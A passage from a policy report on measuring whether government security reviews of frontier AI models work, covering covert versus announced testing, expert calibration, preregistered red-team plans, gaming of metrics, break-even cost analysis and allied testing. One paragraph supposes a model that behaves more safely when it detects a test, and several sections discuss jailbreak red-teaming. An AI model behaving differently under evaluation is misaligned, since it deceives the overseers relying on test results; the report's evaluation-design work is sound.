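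GAO's staff could see why the checkpoint results differed. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched. TSA had still been sending the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

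Headquarters inspectors took much more care. They warned the airport's security chief only moments before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly. They picked airports at random and decided in advance which results they would exclude. Investigators testing AI services would need to take similar precautions, such as using ordinary paid accounts that can't be traced to a government office and testing every service at the same time. They would also need legal protection, because developers' terms of use generally forbid such tests.

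AI reviewers could also copy the comparison between announced and covert testers. Suppose a government team breaks a model's safeguards in 2 of 20 attempts during an announced review, and covert testers with the same skills and techniques succeed in 9 of 20 after release. The released version may have weaker safeguards than the one the developer submitted, or the model may have produced safer responses when it detected a test. Either would be a reason to distrust the result of the announced review.

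Airport testing has been much less successful at showing that security improved. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) describes another round of tests, published in 2017, that covered 20 airports and again found failures by screeners, equipment and procedures. An anonymous source put the failure rate at around 80 per cent, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The fall from 96 per cent may not mean that security improved, because the number of tests is secret and the scenarios may have been easier. There was also no comparison group, since every commercial airport had the same reforms.

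Finding a weakness also didn't guarantee that TSA would fix it. Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that 21 of 22 recommendations were still open about a year after the leaked tests, although he was satisfied with TSA's response. In 2015, TSA set up a formal process for fixing weaknesses across the system. GAO found that by September 2018 inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to this process, and TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, officials took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

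### Asking experts what would have happened

No comparison can measure some parts of the counterfactual, so an evaluator has to ask experts about them. Structured elicitation makes their answers more useful than casual opinions. Experts answer, discuss their reasons and answer again, as in the cyber-risk study by Murray and colleagues. They should answer privately and give a range as well as a best guess. The evaluator should ask specific questions, such as "Of these 20 findings, how many would the developer have discovered by itself before release?", because asking whether the review was valuable would mostly measure whether the experts like the programme.

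The evaluator also has to check whether the experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this that risk analysts have applied to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the evaluator knows or will soon learn, and the estimates of those who do better get more weight.

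Suitable test questions are easy to find in this field. Experts could estimate how many hours the next model will withstand a red team, or what share of machines will have a given patch after 30 days. In June 2026 they could have estimated when an open-weight model would match Mythos 5, then checked their estimates in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

Suppose two experts each give 90 per cent ranges for 20 test questions. The first expert's ranges contain the answer 17 times and the second's 9 times, so the second is far too confident. The first expert thinks that review prevents 0.1 major attacks a year, and the second thinks it prevents 0.5. A simple average gives 0.3, but if the evaluator gives the first expert nine-tenths of the weight, the estimate falls to 0.14.

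Doing well on test questions doesn't guarantee good answers about what would have happened without review, which nobody can fully observe. Reviewers could observe part of it by withholding a random half of their less serious findings for ten days early in a review, while the developer continues its own testing. The developer would then get the full list, with enough time to make repairs before release. If it had already discovered some of the withheld findings during those ten days, the review wasn't needed to find them.

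If experts predicted that the developer would find 30 per cent of the withheld flaws, and it found 12 of 20 (60 per cent), they overestimated the review's contribution. In the invented programme with 10 findings, raising the share that others would have caught from 30 to 60 per cent cuts the estimated averted loss from $24.5 million to $14 million. The true averted loss could be even lower, because the developer would have kept looking after the ten days ended.

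No such method exists for the number of people who would have used an unrepaired flaw in a serious attack. Experts who are very good at judging what a developer would have found may know very little about criminals' plans. The evaluator should publish every expert's estimate on that question along with the average, since an average of 0.14 attacks a year means something different if half the panel answered zero.

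## Keeping records and reaching a verdict

An official who can choose among findings, patch dates, near misses and expert estimates will usually find one that supports the verdict they already wanted. If ten independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of showing a clear improvement when nothing has improved, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. A review body can guard against this by deciding before each test what it will measure and how it will respond to each result. An auditor can then check whether the body kept to the plan.

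### Registering a test in advance

Advance registration means lodging a dated plan with a third party before testing starts. Leading medical journals began to require it for clinical trials in 2005, because researchers had too often reported the outcomes that looked good and left out the rest. A plan for a security review needs four entries, shown here with invented examples:

| Entry | Example |
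|---|---|
| Harm category | Help with attacks on hospital networks |
| Threshold | An average of 20 expert hours to a universal jailbreak |
| Planned effort | Three testers working separately for 20 hours each |
| Decision | If any tester succeeds, the developer repairs the safeguard and the team retests it before trusted partners get the model; if none does, the release goes ahead |

The planned search time has to suit the threshold. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate and a model takes 20 hours on average to break, a 20-hour search would find nothing 37 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for 60 hours in total. But 60 hours would also produce a jailbreak in about a quarter of models that take 200 hours on average, so some good safeguards would go back for repair. Officials should decide beforehand whether they can accept both error rates.

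Writing down the decision a test is meant to inform shows whether the test is worth running. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) relays advice from its French counterpart that evaluators with limited time should first decide which results would change the next step. If officials would approve the release whatever the testers found, the testers' time might be better spent on another safeguard.

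A red team can set its goal, hours, tools and definition of success before testing and record any departures from them, even though it can't list its attacks in advance because testers adapt to each reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check that they have enough test items to detect a difference, and document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Its guidance doesn't cover red-team tests, so review bodies would have to adapt it.

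Testers should still follow up unexpected findings after registering their plan. If a team looking for attacks on hospitals finds one on water systems, the developer should fix that weakness too. The team should list it separately as an unplanned finding, since nobody had set aside a fixed number of hours to look for it.

As with the lottery for second teams, developers shouldn't see the plan until they have handed over the final version of the model. On the day it registers the plan, the review body can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic does for software flaws it hasn't yet disclosed. The review body can later use the hash to prove that nobody has rewritten the plan.

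### During the test and after release

Reviewers need one log that records the exact model version, each tester's hours and tools, the computing time, why each search ended and every change to the plan. It should also include dated entries for findings and testing accidents. Staff should correct a mistake by adding a new entry, because an auditor can't check an entry that someone has overwritten.

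Before seeing the test results, officials should also write down what they would do about the model without them. If they did this for 20 reviews and changed their minds in four after seeing the results, those four would be direct evidence that testing informed the government. The other 16 might still have led to repairs, but they couldn't support that claim.

Ninety days after release, reviewers count the flaws that escaped review, repeat the successful attacks on the version customers are using, and measure how many machines have the patches that came from early access. They also check whether attackers can now get the same ability from a model with weaker safeguards. The results are ready in time to improve the review of the developer's next model.

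A 90-day check would miss most data breaches because organisations are slow to discover them. After a year, reviewers can look for attacks that used the model, have the same panel score near misses from both years, and compare experts' forecasts with what happened. They should also tally the review's downsides, including delays and accidents. When they change an old severity rating, they should keep the original beside the new one.

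### Measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What it can support | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious new findings with confirmed repairs | Review closed weaknesses that the developer had missed | Report one weakness as several, or inflate severity |
| Hours to a universal jailbreak | One model's safeguards resist experts longer than another's | Assign weaker testers or withhold tools |
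| Clean result, with the share of planted flaws caught | Serious flaws of the tested kind are unlikely | Plant flaws that are easy to find |
| Escape rate after 90 days | Reviews are missing fewer serious flaws | Discourage outsiders from looking |
| Machines patched at release | Defenders used their head start | Count patches issued, or only well-run partners |
| Scored near misses | Some dangers came closer to serious harm than others | Change the panel, or stop searching for events |
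| Change in reviewed models minus change in unreviewed ones | Review had an effect of roughly this size | Pick the comparison group after seeing the results |
| Major attacks | A large change over many years | Redefine "major" |

### Paying reviewers by the finding

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. The following example, with invented figures, shows how quickly a measure could become less reliable in a review programme.

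A red team has 200 hours. A minor flaw takes 5 hours to find and document, and a serious one takes 50. On a fixed salary, the team spends 150 hours on serious flaws and 50 on minor ones, and reports 3 serious and 10 minor findings. Officials then decide to pay $10,000 per finding, so an hour spent on minor flaws earns $2,000 and an hour spent on serious ones earns $200. The team switches entirely to minor flaws, and its total findings rise from 13 to 40 while its serious findings fall from 3 to 0.

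Paying $150,000 for a serious flaw would raise its value to $3,000 an hour, but reviewers would then profit by rating minor flaws as serious. Ratings can be too high even without that incentive, as they were in Project Glasswing.

Bug bounties pay per finding, and they can work well because the company can reject duplicates and trivial reports. They are a good way to buy extra searching, but they don't measure a review well. A government body could pay testers for their time, have a separate panel rate severity, and occasionally plant a flaw to check that the testers are still trying.

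Goodhart's law can apply even when no one is paid to meet a target. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure. A review body that reported only scores from automated tests might gradually give up the expert attacks that find universal jailbreaks.

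### Break-even analysis

Even with honest records, officials will be unsure how much harm the review prevents, and they still have to decide whether to pay for another year of it. They can use break-even analysis to work out how much harm the review would have to prevent to justify its cost. The White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules, recommends this method for rules with important benefits that an agency can't quantify.

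Suppose, using invented figures, that a review programme costs $100 million a year. Of this, $30 million pays for staff and computing, $60 million is the cost of delaying useful products, and $10 million is the expected cost of accidents during testing. The attack it is meant to prevent would cost $20 billion.

**Cut needed in the yearly chance of an attack = yearly cost ÷ loss per attack = $100 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.5 percentage points**

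The programme pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 200 years on average. Whether that is plausible depends on how likely the attack would be without review:

| Yearly chance without review | Share of attacks that review must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | Impossible, even if review prevented every attack |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% |

A decision-maker who doesn't know how large the effect of review is can often set an upper limit on it. Suppose 30 per cent of such attacks would rely on a reviewed model, and half of those attackers could switch to another tool. Review can then prevent at most 15 per cent of attacks. If the yearly chance of an attack is 2 per cent, the programme can't break even, because it would have to prevent 25 per cent of attacks. If the chance is 5 per cent, it would have to prevent 10 per cent, which is two-thirds of the attacks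 it could prevent. The decision-maker then has a narrower question to put to experts, and a reason to pay for better evidence on how many attackers could switch.

*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applies the method to a proposed US rule on the documents travellers must show at land borders. The paper uses an insurance model, which weights thousands of possible terrorist attacks by their probability, to estimate an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule therefore had to reduce terrorism losses by 7 to 13 per cent to cover its cost. The required reduction would be 14 to 26 per cent if the true risk were half the estimate, and 3.5 to 6.6 per cent if it were double. LaTourrette and Willis stress that such an analysis shows "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve".

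The Department of Homeland Security has also used a simpler version based on a single attack. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes how the department analysed a proposed security programme for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive. The department took the cost of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and calculated how often the programme would have to prevent a similar attack to offset its own cost. This version doesn't account for terrorists who can't get the chemical and may use a vehicle or a gun instead. LaTourrette and Willis prefer to model many kinds of attack together because a single scenario can't show whether a rule has reduced the risk or only shifted it to another kind of attack. Their approach also suits AI review, because attackers can switch to another model.

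### Choosing the loss figure

Critics object that an official can justify almost any programme by naming a large enough disaster. Cybersecurity rules are open to this objection when agencies estimate their costs but don't quantify their benefits. GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* puts the cost of the Coast Guard's 2025 cybersecurity rule for ships and ports at about $138.7 million a year, and notes that the agency couldn't quantify the benefits. CISA (2024) estimated that its proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents would cost $244.6 million a year, but described the benefits only in words.

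The U.S. Coast Guard's 2025 rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, discusses a 2017 attack that cost a shipping company nearly $300 million. To justify its cost, the rule would have to prevent one attack of that size about every two years, or one $20 billion attack every 144 years. The agency also argues that the benefits may be substantial if the rule stops an attack by terrorists or a hostile state, and that the public fear such an attack would cause is a further harm, though it can't put a figure on either.

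For the invented AI programme, a loss of $1 trillion would lower the required cut to 0.01 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The objection is right about a loss figure on its own. It is weaker when officials must also state how likely that loss is. If experts put the chance of a trillion-dollar attack at 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.001 per cent, a programme that needs a cut of 0.01 percentage points can't break even on that attack. It is better still to add up attacks of several sizes:

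| Loss per attack | Yearly chance without review | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| $20 billion | 2% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million |
| Total | | $600 million |

On these invented figures, a programme costing $100 million has to prevent 17 per cent of the expected loss to cover its cost. Someone who thinks the largest attack is ten times as likely will get 7 per cent. That attack, the rarest event, still strongly affects the answer, but the two sides can now see which number they disagree about.

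Officials can also set the loss too low. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, points out that agencies turn to break-even analysis because they can't estimate a risk, so there is little reason to trust them to set its upper and lower limits. They tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, and several years without one can strengthen the habit. Farber also worries that a simple calculation gives people too much confidence in subjective judgements. These are good reasons to publish a range and to have people outside the programme choose the losses and probabilities.

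Officials can use the same method to decide how much testing to buy. The U.S. Coast Guard considered requiring penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into an organisation's systems, every year instead of every five years. Annual tests would have cost $54.7 million a year, compared with $11.2 million a year for the five-year schedule, and the agency rejected them as too expensive. If each attack cost $300 million, the extra tests would have paid for themselves by preventing one more attack about every seven years. An AI review body could use the same calculation to decide whether to spend a second hundred hours testing a model.

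Officials can also register the rule for the final verdict. They might agree to renew the programme if its confirmed results make the break-even figure plausible, and to change it if testers keep finding serious flaws but the repairs fail. They might shrink it if two years pass with no serious new findings, provided that the testers caught most planted flaws and developers outside the scheme improved just as much. Without those conditions, officials would also shrink a programme whose tests had led developers to take more care.

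### Secrecy and publication

There is a good case for classifying the tests themselves. Developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, or hold its score just below a threshold they don't know. A realistic task may also draw on intelligence about how foreign agencies break into networks, and publishing the task would reveal what the government has learned. AISI says one advantage of state evaluators is that they can use national security information. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would not disclose its methods or detailed results, to prevent manipulation.

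These reasons cover test tasks, attack methods and probably the exact threshold. They don't cover the number of hours testers spent or the share of repairs that held. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies and for developers. Applied to security review, that might mean:

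| Audience | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Public | Reviews completed, hours, new findings by severity, repair and escape rates, delays, costs, and hashes of the registered plans |
| Cleared auditors and legislators | The plans, thresholds, model names, findings, accidents and decisions |
| Developer | Every finding about its own model, with the steps needed to reproduce it |

The Canadian advice is to withhold dangerous material, attack techniques and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. Evaluators can describe how they built a private test without publishing it. They should also disclose any ties to the developer and give confidence intervals. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89, so another model that answers 87 may be no better.

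Published totals can reveal more than officials intend when they cover few models. If only one company released a covered model in September, attackers would know where to look from a report of one unrepaired finding that month. Reviewers could avoid this by publishing totals twice a year and leaving out each finding until a retest confirms the repair. The British institute already publishes some results, such as its trends report, and shares findings with companies, security agencies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

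### Auditors and outside assessors

Published totals are reliable only if the underlying records are, and the public can't inspect those records. Inspectors general and GAO already audit classified programmes, and the congressional intelligence committees oversee the NSA, so there are people with the clearances to check them. They should first compare the registered plans with the reported results. If a review body registered 30 tests and reported 24, the auditor should ask what happened to the other six.

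The auditor can then rerun a random sample of findings. Suppose a programme reports 60 findings and 6 of them are false. An auditor who reruns 10 has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one false finding, and rerunning 23 raises that to 95 per cent. The auditor can do this after release, so it need not delay a model.

The Federation of American Scientists wants to involve outside experts earlier, by having the Department of War appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards for covered models. It suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a rejected hospital or utility could see why it was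 rejected. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because these centres already have defence contracts and technical staff.

The centres would be independent of AI companies, since their agreements restrict outside work, but much less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support and tied long-term to the agency that sponsors them. That relationship is supposed to help them give objective advice, and they may well catch technical mistakes in a benchmark. But a centre that depends on the Department of War would find it awkward to conclude that the NSA, part of the same department, had exaggerated the programme's success. Outside assessors would therefore be a poor replacement for an auditor who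 reports to Congress, though a useful addition.

### What allies can add

Allied governments can provide a second opinion that doesn't depend on the American budget. Several members of the International Network have already tested AI agents together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan that included fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Joint work helps testers agree on methods. They also need blind parallel tests, in which two teams examine the same frozen version of a model without seeing each other's results, to learn how much their results depend on who does the testing.

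Suppose one team breaks a model in 6 hours and an equally well-equipped allied team takes 18 hours to break the same model. If the model's successor then takes 12 hours to break, that result would not justify announcing that safeguards have become twice as strong, because changing the team alone tripled the time.

Yes-or-no judgements need an allowance for chance. In another invented case, two teams each judge 50 safeguards, pass 35 and fail 15, and agree on 40 of the 50. That is 80 per cent agreement, but teams passing 70 per cent at random would agree 58 per cent of the time. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

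**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52**

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. These teams scored about halfway between the two, so a pass from just one of them deserves some caution. Agreement between teams can also overstate how reliable they are, because two teams that use the same software and public test questions may miss the same problems.

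An agreed severity scale would remove some of the disagreement. Before rating real findings, teams could separately rate the same 20 sample findings, compare their ratings and rewrite any definition they had interpreted differently.

Allies can also pool their records of near misses, which are rare in any one country. By the earlier formula, a country that records four serious near misses a year would need about four and a half years to detect that the true rate had halved. Five such countries together would need about 11 months, but only if the rate falls in all five. They would also have to remove duplicates, since several countries may record the same near miss.

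Access is the most immediate obstacle. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British institute can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, which proved insufficient for a time in September. The institute isn't asking for such powers over development either, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to shared standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The American centre is a member of the network, but CAISI (2026) said it would use the discussions to advocate US interests as well as sound measurement. Those interests may not include giving foreign testers an unreleased American model.

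The United States routinely shares intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia, but it is much less likely to share a classified benchmark with all nine other members. Each extra team also raises the risk of a model leak or a testing accident.

Allies can avoid most of these problems by starting with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British and American centres have already tested Kimi K3 together. Several teams could attack the next such model separately, with the same number of hours and a registered plan, and publish how much their results differed. When allies next had to compare results on a secret model, they would know how much two teams' results can differ.
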